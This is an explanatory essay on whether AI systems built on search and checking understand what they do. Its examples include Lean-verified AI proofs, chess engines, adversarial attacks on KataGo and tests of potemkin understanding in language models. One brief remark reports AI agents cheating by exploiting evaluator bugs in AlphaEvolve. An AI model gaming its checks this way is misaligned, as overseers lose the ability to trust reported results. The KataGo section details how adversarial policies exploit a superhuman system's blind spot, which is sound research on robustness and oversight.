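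*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. The proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and it doesn't cover bugs in the software that turns con-leche into a running program. So the developers also made a version in another programming language, where the same bug is unlikely to occur. Both versions accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In *Riemann con leche*, con-leche's creator, Breitner (2026), adds that he hasn't yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to. Uninvited cheating remains a theoretical worry for Lean, although it was a practical problem with AlphaEvolve's evaluators.

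A sound kernel also doesn't check whether a theorem is the one people wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, warns that people need to run extra tests when an AI has written the code. OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers the month before, about 45% of them with Lean code, and nobody had yet run those tests systematically.

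The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short, and experts had agreed on it for years, but software is harder to specify. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) had AI agents prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, which people can leave to the kernel to check. But they rest on about 26,000 lines that describe what the processor does and what "secure" means, and the kernel can't confirm that those are right. The checker reduces the amount that somebody needs to understand by a factor of 250, but what remains is still long.

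### What mathematicians want from a proof

Many mathematicians accept that the AI results are true but object to how AI companies pursue them. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) is a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Tao, one of the signatories, posted it in September. The signatories write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because it required new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. If AI companies produce solutions faster than anyone can absorb them, the number of solved problems no longer measures that understanding and insight.

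The Jacobian counterexample shows what understanding adds to a checked answer. In July, Mathew complained that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story" about the counterexample (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*). Such a story appeared within days, and Tao's version starts by multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one to get a cubic. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) comes from three such pairs, because any of its three factors can be the linear one. Similarly, Alpöge's map sends three points to the same place. The map is this multiplication, restricted in a particular way and written in different coordinates. Tao admits he has no fully satisfactory geometric reason why one step works.

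The geometric explanation soon proved useful. In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) used the construction to produce counterexamples in every dimension above two that send as many points as one likes to the same place. Adding unchanged coordinates to Alpöge's map also gives counterexamples in higher dimensions, but Gao proved that the new four- and five-dimensional examples differ from those.

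The Riemann proof hasn't reached that stage. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein has drafted a guide to the proof with help from several AI systems. The guide's second version has 265 pages and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements, none of which it proves outright. The 76,000-line version of the proof is a problem for anyone who equates understanding with compression, since shortening the proof two-hundredfold hasn't yet given people an explanation. Wilkenfeld could answer that the short version has to be in someone's mind before it counts as understanding.

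Journals and conferences could respond by asking authors to explain their proofs, perhaps on video. This could show whether the authors understand their own work, but a correctly proved theorem is true even if its author explains it badly.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, gave the medallists a different answer in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that what counts as understanding has changed before. The proof that classified the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He expects mathematicians to interpret AI proofs collectively, as they did that one. This is plausible if the interpreters can keep up, but the medallists doubt that they can.

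A reliabilist can concede nearly everything in the declaration, because it is about the understanding that people get from mathematics. An overseer who asks whether a theorem is true doesn't need the machine to understand mathematics. But a reliable true-or-false answer isn't enough if the purpose of the work is to learn why something holds. Like the medallists, a medical researcher who wants to know why a treatment works needs an explanation, while a doctor choosing between two treatments may not.

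### Decisions without a checker

The doctor has no equivalent of Lean to confirm that a drug is right for a particular patient, and the patient can't take both options and compare. Most decisions about hiring, lending, sentencing or foreign policy can't be checked this way either. The outcome may become clear only years later, or never, as when an employer rejects an applicant and nobody learns how that person would have performed.

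One substitute is to use more AI to check the work. Anthropic describes how Claude tested an earlier result about the zeta function by having subagents review the proofs, look for counterexamples and prove the result again from scratch. Claude also recommended that a human number theorist validate the findings. Such reviews are useful, but reviewers with the same training may miss the same errors, so ten approvals from them can be much weaker evidence than ten from independent reviewers.

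Usually the overseer has to rely on the system's track record. If a system has been right 3,000 times in a row, an overseer can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000, because a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of such a run. But this holds only if future cases come from the same source as the past ones. Even a long record of adults taking aspirin for headaches wouldn't have revealed the danger of giving it to a child with flu.

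Prime numbers provide an extreme example. The smooth estimate of how many primes lie below a number has been too high at every number where anyone has compared it with an actual count. By ordinary standards, that record is overwhelming evidence that the estimate is always too high. But John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is eventually too low, and that it switches between too high and too low infinitely often. The first known switch is near 10³¹⁶, which mathematicians learned of from a proof because it is far beyond anything a computer could reach by counting.

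A reliabilist can reply that a record should support trust only in similar conditions, and Durán and Formanek would presumably agree. But someone then has to decide which conditions are similar. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raised a general form of this difficulty in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). Any process that produces a belief belongs to many types at once, and the types can have very different rates of success. For example, the model that answered questions about chest X-rays without seeing them was more reliable than radiologists as a system for answering that benchmark's questions, but useless as a system for reading X-rays. Both descriptions fit the same program and record, and the score doesn't show which one a hospital should use.

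To choose between them, the hospital has to know at least whether the model uses the image. A simple test with the image removed would show this, and the hospital would not need to know whether the model understands lungs. But someone has to think of the test, so Durán and Formanek were wise to include expert judgment among their four kinds of evidence. Under their theory, an overseer can trust a machine that has no understanding if someone understands the conditions in which it works.

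## Does competence built on search fail where understanding would hold?

Board games are good for studying when search-based systems fail. The rules are exact, millions of people play well enough to recognize a blunder, and researchers can vary the amount of search without changing the rest of the program.

If search is only another route to understanding, a program should weaken gradually as its search is reduced, and its mistakes should look like those of any weaker player. If search is a substitute for understanding, the program should lose most of its strength when search is removed. It should also get some positions wrong however long it searches, even though people find them easy.

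### Searching a tree

Take a game small enough to search completely. Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Suppose four counters are left and it is your move. A program could choose for you as follows:

1. It generates the moves. You can take one counter, leaving three, or two, leaving two. The program then lists the opponent's replies, your replies to those, and so on until the pile is empty. There are five such lines of play.
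2. It evaluates the end of each line, giving +1 if you took the last counter and −1 if the opponent did.
3. It backs up the values towards the present position. When it is your turn, a position is worth the highest value it can lead to, and when it is the opponent's turn, the lowest.

If you take two counters, the opponent can take the other two, so that move is worth −1. If you take one, the opponent faces three counters and you can take whatever is left after either reply, so that move is worth +1. Once the program knows that taking one wins and that taking two allows a winning reply, it can ignore the opponent's other reply to taking two. Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning.

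With 40 counters there are 165,580,141 lines of play. A person who has noticed that leaving a multiple of three always wins takes one counter without searching. A program can avoid most of the work by remembering the positions it has already evaluated, but that isn't enough for chess, which has about 10⁴⁷ positions according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026).

A chess program therefore stops after some number of moves and applies an evaluation function, a formula that estimates who is winning. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the one in Stockfish, which won the 2016 computer championship. The function added up weighted features such as the pieces on each side, their mobility and the safety of the king. Stockfish played out any pending captures before applying it, because a count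 of pieces in the middle of an exchange is misleading.

How much search a program needs depends on its evaluation function. In the counter game, a program whose function recognized multiples of three would need to look only one move ahead, while a program whose function scored every unfinished position as zero would have to search to the end. Cutting the search can therefore show how much the rest of the program contributes.

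### A network that guides the search

Silver and colleagues built AlphaZero, which uses a neural network in place of the hand-written formula. For each position, the network outputs a probability for every move and an estimate of the result. AlphaZero searches by running many simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows moves that have a high probability, good results so far and few earlier visits, until it reaches a position that isn't yet in the search tree. The network evaluates the new position, and the program averages that value into the estimate for every position along the path. The more often the simulations have visited a move, the more likely AlphaZero is to play it.

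AlphaZero began by playing at random against itself. After each batch of games, training raised the network's probabilities for the moves the search had ranked highest and brought its estimates of each game's outcome closer to the actual result. The improved network strengthened the search, which then produced better examples for training the network.

AlphaZero, trained on thousands of specialized chips, overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, it won 28 games and drew the rest. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 70 million. At a minute per move, that is 4.8 million positions against 4.2 billion. Silver and colleagues call AlphaZero's method "arguably a more 'human-like' approach to search". It is more selective than Stockfish's, but a person considers far fewer than 4.8 million positions before making a move.

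### Taking the search away

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) measured how much playing strength chess programs keep when their search is removed. They held a tournament in which AlphaZero and a similar program, Leela Chess Zero, played both with 400 simulations per move and with their networks alone. They also entered their own network, which uses no explicit search. They reported the results as Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 91%.

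| Program | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Network from Ruoss and colleagues | 2,299 | none |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per move | none | 2,935 |

AlphaZero with search would score about 94% against AlphaZero without it. (Even the version without search looks one move ahead, because a network that only evaluates positions has to evaluate the position after each legal move.) Removing search therefore weakens play a lot, but networks without it can still be strong. The network from Ruoss and colleagues has a tournament rating of 2,299, and it reached 2,895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Leela without search has a higher tournament rating than that network.

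A gradual decline in strength is not enough to show understanding, because a blind search also weakens gradually as its budget shrinks. How well the program plays with no search is more informative. A program that knew only the rules would play at random, whereas Leela's network still plays very well.

Ruoss and colleagues trained their network on positions from 10 million human games. Stockfish spent a twentieth of a second on each legal move in each position and estimated the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years. The network learned to predict these estimates and plays the move with the highest prediction. Looking up memorized positions can't explain its strength, because it solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles and only 1.3% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data.

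So the search happened before the game, and the network learned something general from the results. It may also do some searching internally as each layer processes the position in turn. In smaller experiments that kept the number of weights fixed, a network with eight layers solved about 80% of the puzzles, compared with 55% for one with two layers. Other researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside a chess network.

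The network does have strange gaps. In a completely won position, it sometimes switches from one winning plan to another and can end up with a draw, where a club player would finish the game. This happens partly because the training data scored every forced checkmate at 100%, whether it took three moves or thirty. The network also has no record of its earlier moves. Ruoss and colleagues worked around the problem by letting Stockfish choose when the top five moves all scored above 99%, so the grandmaster rating includes a little help from search. In this case, the odd mistakes come from a system without search, and adding search fixes them.

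### Fortresses

In chess, a fortress is a position in which the weaker side can't win but has arranged its pieces so that the stronger side can't make progress. A strong player may recognize one at a glance by seeing that the attacking pieces have no way in. Engines have often scored such positions as winning for the stronger side because it has more pieces.

More search can make little difference. Suppose White is a rook ahead in a chess game but can't break through. After ten more moves White is still a rook ahead, so the evaluation function scores the end of every line as winning, and backing up those scores gives the present position a winning score too. The rules declare a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, but if each side had only two sensible moves at every turn, the search would have to follow 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, lines to reach that point.

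*Diversifying AI* (2023), a study of creative play with AlphaZero, collects positions that are hard for engines, including several fortresses. In another position, the losing side has many moves that delay checkmate, and an engine has to calculate them even though a person can see that none will help. The collection also includes a puzzle that both grandmasters and engines failed to solve, so people don't always have the advantage.

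Some engines do better. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, describes a fortress in which the team's own network found the only move that draws and evaluated the position as drawn.

Leela is one of the strongest current engines, and a version based on the same kind of network won a computer championship cup in 2023. Strong chess programs therefore don't have to misjudge fortresses. But one success doesn't establish how often today's engines still go wrong, or whether Leela's network has grasped why the attackers can't get in. It may instead have learned what drawn positions tend to look like. Moving a single pawn to open a hole in the fortress would help distinguish these explanations, because only a network that had grasped the reason should reliably change its evaluation.

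### The attack on KataGo

The best-studied failure of a search-based program comes from Go. Players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling all its liberties. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, combines a network with tree search, much as AlphaZero does. Even without search, it plays at about the level of a top-100 European player.

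Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers started with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

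The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It used a trick with the scoring rules that led KataGo to end the game too early. The researchers blocked the trick and trained a new attacker with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The new attacker lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds and captures the ring. The table shows its results against KataGo at different amounts of search, where a visit is one simulation.

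| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than any human player with 4,096 visits per move. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Yet the attacker loses to amateur Go players.

More search helped, but much less than one might expect, probably because the network guides the search. If the network evaluates the ring as safe, the simulations rarely explore moves that would rescue it, and the positions they do reach get the same mistaken evaluation. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

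People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and won more than 90% of his own against a highly ranked KataGo program online, without a computer's help. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

KataGo is much harder to beat in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match against it with a two-stone head start, as Kwon (2026) reports in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… '인간지능' 희망을 봤다*. The *Yangcheng Evening News* report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts the value of that head start at about 17 points and adds that KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. So the world's best player needed two extra stones to win by playing well, while Pelrine could give away nine and win with the ring. A system that was only a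 little weaker than its rating suggested would not produce that contrast.

### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with rings to start a small share of its training games. The original attacker soon stopped winning. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of its games against an updated KataGo with 4,096 visits.

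Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was the developers' own, which gave KataGo much more practice with rings. A new attacker still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The second defence was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat each attacker and a new attacker then learned to beat KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier attackers but lost 42% of its games to the last one at 65,536 visits. More search was nearly a complete defence against another attacker, trained separately with less than 5% of the computing power, which beat the final KataGo in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

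The third defence replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The transformer lost 78% of its games to an adapted ring attack at 65,536 visits.

These results are from 2024, and KataGo has continued to train since. Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion, said on a livestream in August 2026 that people can still beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", even with a handicap of nine stones. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a report on the news site Phoenix, does not name a version or describe any test games. His claim suggests that the weakness remains, but a new attack on a current network would be much better evidence.

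### A missing concept or a blind spot?

David Wu, who created KataGo, offered an explanation in the discussion below *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In KataGo's type of network, each point on the board exchanges information only with its neighbours at every layer. A simple way to count a group's liberties is for each stone to add its own to the number received from one side and pass the total on. This works for a row of stones or a branching group, but in a ring the total returns to stones that have already been counted, and their liberties are added again. If a ring has two liberties left and the count goes round three times, the total is six, and a group in urgent danger appears safe.

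Wu also reported that the wrong evaluation disappears when someone edits a position to break the ring but keeps the inner group surrounded. Large rings that matter occur naturally in perhaps fewer than one game in a thousand, so self-play did little to train the network to use a better method. Wu was more than 70% confident in the general explanation. The vision transformer's later failure suggests that neighbour-to-neighbour counting isn't the whole cause, but the shortage of examples remains a plausible one.

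Some commenters found this weakness less remarkable, since an attacker that could query a perfect copy of Magnus Carlsen millions of times would presumably find traps for him too. But Carlsen would learn from the first few losses, whereas the attacked copy of KataGo could not change. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the later experiments, another commenter suggested that the newer attacks only push the disaster a few steps beyond what the network can predict.

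Distance can't explain everything, because Tseng and colleagues also found a "gift" attack that relies on a trap only two or three moves deep. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones because it overlooks a rule against repeating a position. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but became less effective as KataGo searched more. That looks like an ordinary blind spot, which a player could correct by looking more carefully.

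The ring is harder to dismiss. People see the various rings as the same problem, and find one about as hard to defend against as another. KataGo learned to handle the rings in its training games but failed on rings of a different size or with a different group inside. A player who understood a group's liberties as a set of points, each counted once, would not need to learn each shape separately. So the evidence favours the view that KataGo lacks a concept, though a narrow one. This fits Freeborn's idea of fractured understanding well, because KataGo's knowledge of groups works almost everywhere but fails in cases no human player would expect. Wu, quoted in Scientific American, calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

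The attack is therefore weak evidence against search. The fault lies in the learned network, the part of KataGo that most resembles understanding, and KataGo loses most often when it doesn't search at all. A search that followed every line to its end would count the liberties correctly, because it would only have to apply the rules. But KataGo can't search everything, so it has to rely on the network to decide what to leave out.

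### Many attempts at one question

Researchers can run a similar experiment on language models. They ask a model the same question many times, with some randomness in each answer, and have a checker pick out any correct one. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 250 attempts.

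Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Large Language Monkeys* on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems from public software projects. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result at the time was 43%. Today's leading models fix most bugs of this kind on the first attempt, but the 2024 result still shows how much a model's chances can vary between problems. If every problem had had a 15.9% chance of success, 20 attempts would have solved about 97% of them. Instead, 44% remained unsolved after 250 attempts, so the model's chances must have been close to zero on many of them.

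A system that makes many attempts can also succeed by luck. If the answers to an exam are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a system that guesses at random has a 64% chance of getting a given question right at least once in 1,024 tries. A proof or a working program is much harder to produce by chance.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) used this method to study what reinforcement learning does for language models. Usually, a model is given problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes its successful attempts more likely. The paper concludes that this training adds no new ways of reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with many attempts the original "base" models solved a wider range of problems.

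An invented case shows how both can be true. Suppose a base model solves problems A and B 1% of the time each. Training raises its success rate on A to 60%, which makes the search for an answer much shorter, but lowers its success rate on B to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 1% to 30%. With 256 attempts, the base model has a 92% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model almost certainly solves A but never solves B, so its average is 50%.

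However, the claim that the reasoning was already in the base model needs a limit on the number of attempts. A program that plays random legal chess moves will eventually produce every brilliant game ever played. But if it chooses among 30 moves each time, its chance of matching one player's next 40 moves is about 1 in 10⁵⁹, so nobody would say it could already play that way. AlphaZero started as roughly such a program and became superhuman by training on the results of its own search.

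*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts much of the 2025 result but disputes that it is a general limit. In standard training, the model learns only from successful attempts, so it learns nothing from problems where every attempt fails, and those are the problems that would require new abilities. The paper argues that training with a curriculum can overcome this. It proposes testing whether problems that the base model failed to solve in a large fixed number of attempts become solvable in the same number after training. This is a reasonable test, but to rule out lucky guesses and stored solutions, it would need new problems with answers that are hard to guess.

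### Changing the search budget

An overseer who can control a system's search budget can measure how much the system relies on search, which a single score doesn't show. Suppose two systems each solve 80% of a set of problems with their full search budgets, but when allowed only one attempt, the first solves 75% and the second solves 5%. The second system depends much more on its checker, so its performance would probably drop more on a new task without a reliable checker. If its checker is sound and the budget is always available, though, the overseer may have no reason to prefer the first.

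The errors that remain at the largest search budget deserve more attention than the size of the drop. KataGo kept making mistakes about rings even with far more search, which suggested a fault in its evaluation, whereas the gift trap became less effective as search increased. An overseer could address an error like the gift trap by giving the system more computing time, but for the mistakes about rings, the developers would have to change the network or keep the system away from such cases.

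High performance on a small budget does not prove understanding either. The search may have happened in advance, as it did for the chess network from Ruoss and colleagues, or it may happen inside the system before it answers.

The experiments so far can't show whether dependence on search makes a system brittle, because changing a program's search budget also changes its strength. A direct test would compare two Go programs that are equally strong in ordinary play, one with a weak network and a lot of search, the other with a strong network and very little search. Researchers would train attackers against both with the same amount of computing power, then have club players identify the losses that a club player could easily have avoided. If the program with more search lost far more games this way, and still did when both programs had more time per move, that would be strong evidence that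 search had been compensating for a lack of understanding. If both lost this way about equally often, an overseer would do better to ask which situations the training had left out than how many positions the program examines.

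## Can questions about explaining, applying and varying a concept separate the two?

Researchers can cut a Go program's search budget and see how much skill is left, but most people who rely on a language model can only ask it questions. Teachers are in the same position with their students, so they ask them to explain an idea, apply it to an example and then handle a version that wasn't in the lessons. AI researchers have tried all three on language models, and the results depend a good deal on how they set the questions.

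### Why exams work on people

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) start by asking why a short exam can show that a person understands a concept. People could misunderstand any concept in endless ways, but in practice they make only a few systematic mistakes. For example, someone who believes the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out all the usual misunderstandings.

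The argument has a formal version. Let X be all the pieces of text that bear on a concept, such as definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f that gives a piece of text 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and 0 if it isn't, and f* is the correct interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set S of such pieces with the property that any person whose f matches f* on all of S also matches it everywhere else. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it matches f* on a keystone but not everywhere. (The name comes from the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.)

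An exam designed for people is a valid test of a language model only if models misunderstand things in the ways people do. Suppose people hold only three views about haiku: that the lines have 5, 7 and 5 syllables, that they have 5, 8 and 5, or that any three-line poem will do. Asking how many syllables the middle line has is then a keystone, because only people with the correct view answer seven. A model might also answer seven, because its training data gave that number thousands of times, and still accept any short poem about a frog as a haiku. In this example no person holds that view, so no teacher has written a question to catch it.

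### Defining a concept and using it

In their experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues used the definition of a concept as its keystone. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and 11 psychological biases. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. For each concept that a model had defined correctly, the researchers then tested whether it could use the concept in three kinds of task:

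- classifying, or deciding whether an example is an instance of the concept;
- generating an instance that also meets some extra conditions;
- editing an example so that it becomes an instance or stops being one.

GPT-4o, for example, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but then wrote lines that didn't fit it. When the researchers asked about those lines, it answered correctly that they didn't rhyme.

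The failure rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 each for generating and editing. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions gets half of them wrong, so the researchers doubled the share of wrong classifications to make 1 stand for guessing. The models got about 28% of the classifications wrong. According to the paper's appendix, only the classification figures are doubled, but at least one critic has halved all three, which makes generating and editing look easier for the models than classifying. The detailed results support the appendix. GPT-4o has a failure rate of 0.78 for generating game theory examples, with one attempt for each of nine concepts. That matches seven failures out of nine, whereas half of 0.78 would mean three and a half failures.

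Some of the failures may have little to do with the concepts. One game theory task was to invent a three-by-three table of payoffs in which all the numbers differ and exactly a given number of outcomes are Pareto optimal. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. An economics student who understands this could easily get the task wrong on a first attempt without scratch paper. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed all nine game theory generation tasks, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed none of the generation tasks on psychological biases. The classification questions about biases used posts from a Reddit forum, and the right answer was the majority view of three psychologists. Some of those posts probably leave room for disagreement.

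A more basic problem is that nobody gave the same questions to people. The paper includes some mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, such as the lines that don't rhyme. These examples show that potemkins exist, but not how many of the failures are potemkins. Students memorize definitions too, as Wilkenfeld's fellow student memorized his proof. If many people who can define a concept fail to use it, a definition isn't a keystone for people either.

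Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipate this. They also tried larger keystones, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition, and report that models still often got at least one of ten further questions wrong. That is a demanding test, since a model that is right 90% of the time would get all ten right only 35% of the time. Even so, a model that misclassifies more than a quarter of the examples of concepts it has just defined can't have a good grasp of all of them. Lookup explains this pattern well, because definitions are short and common in training data, while a new example has no stored answer.

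### Agreeing with oneself

A person who thinks haiku have a 5-8-5 pattern has a wrong idea but applies it consistently. To test whether models are also consistent, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models produce instances and non-instances of each concept, and later asked each model to classify its own examples. Undoing the doubling in the reported scores gives an average self-contradiction rate of 11%, ranging from 1.5% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1, a "reasoning model" trained to write out long working before it answers, contradicted itself less often than DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly (2% against 6.5%). This may not reflect a firmer grasp of the concepts, because long working lets a model draft an example, check it and try another, which is a small search.

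In another procedure, each model wrote new questions on concepts it had just answered a question about, answered them and graded its own answers. It also graded versions of the answers in which it had deliberately put a mistake. The grades were wrong about 31% of the time. Claude, for instance, wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that the two are third cousins, and then marked the answer wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call 31% a lower bound on misunderstanding, since a model may also accept its own wrong answers. But the figure includes slips in counting generations, which people who know what a cousin is also make.

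In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) ran tests related to the original experiment on defining and using concepts, but didn't repeat it. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when they judged their own valid examples and 0.67 for invalid ones. The midpoint, 0.78, equals the 2025 average on the same scale. This match doesn't show that nothing had changed, because GPT-4o, which had the worst score in 2025, agreed with itself almost perfectly on several of the new tests. The scores evidently depend heavily on which concepts the researchers choose and how they word the questions.

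Mancoridis and Hitzig also compared models' self-consistency with their record on a set of physician-confirmed clinical mistakes. The more self-consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores on medical exam questions. With only ten models, this is weak evidence, and within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes about it. Much of the link came from one test, in which a model gives a right answer for an incomplete reason and then judges the reason. A model that tends to approve whatever it reads would look consistent on several of the tests and might also approve medical advice that leaves out a warning. An overseer should not take consistency for understanding, since LOOK-UP, the table of measured falls, is always consistent.

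### Changing a familiar problem

Another approach is to change a problem that models do well on so that the same method still works. In base ten, 58 + 36 = 94. In base nine, one carries at nine, so 8 + 6 makes one nine with five left over, and the answer is 105. Someone who understands carrying can do this slowly after a minute's explanation. A system that has only absorbed many base-ten sums will tend to answer 94, which is more informative than the low score because it shows that the system was adding in base ten. In 2023, GPT-4 was much worse at two-digit addition in base nine than in base ten.

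GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 test from Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues, applied the idea to school mathematics. Nwadike and colleagues describe it as replacing a fixed set of questions with many controlled variants, so that memorized items help less. A question might ask how many pencils Maya has left if she buys 4 boxes of 6 and gives away 5. A variant changes the name and the numbers, and a harder one adds that two of the pencils are shorter than the rest. Models of that time lost some accuracy when the numbers changed and much more when the question contained an irrelevant remark, because some models subtracted the number in the remark.

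Those results come from models that developers have replaced. Claude has since helped find the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and it would be very surprising if it failed the problem about Maya's pencils. But finding a proof doesn't test whether a model ignores irrelevant remarks. An overseer who wants to know should run the variants on the current system with its programming tools switched off, because otherwise it could write a short program for base-nine sums instead of doing them itself.

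Changing the numbers in a question reveals whether a system looked up the answer, but not whether it found the answer by search. A program that tries every whole number from 0 to 999 and checks each against the question's conditions does equally well on the original and on every variant. To tell search from understanding, a test has to make the number of possible answers grow much faster than the difficulty for someone who sees how the problem works.

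### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disk at a time, never onto a smaller one, until the stack stands on the third peg. One method solves it for any number of disks. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks need 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

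Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this and three other puzzles to reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. The models solved small towers, began to fail at about eight disks and soon fell to nearly zero accuracy. They wrote more working as the towers grew, but less near the point of collapse, although most were far below their output limits. Including the solution method in the question didn't help. With ten disks, Claude made its first mistake after more than 100 moves, but with twelve it made one before the fiftieth move. Claude also solved five disks almost perfectly but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web, which would explain the failure if Claude relies on lookup.

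Within days, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply mostly written by Claude Opus, blamed the experiment's design for the models' failures. Some of the river-crossing puzzles, those with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, have no solution, so models scored zero on them. On the Tower of Hanoi, models sometimes stopped partway, with a note that this was to keep the answer from getting too long. Lawsen therefore asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and several models wrote a correct one.

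The objection about the boat is right, but the one about length is only partly right. A move takes about ten tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, so the limit of 64,000 tokens left room for about 12 disks. Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed well before that, and that the trials with programs were few. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reran the puzzle with a limit of 30,000 tokens and found that no answer reached it, though models may still have cut their answers short.

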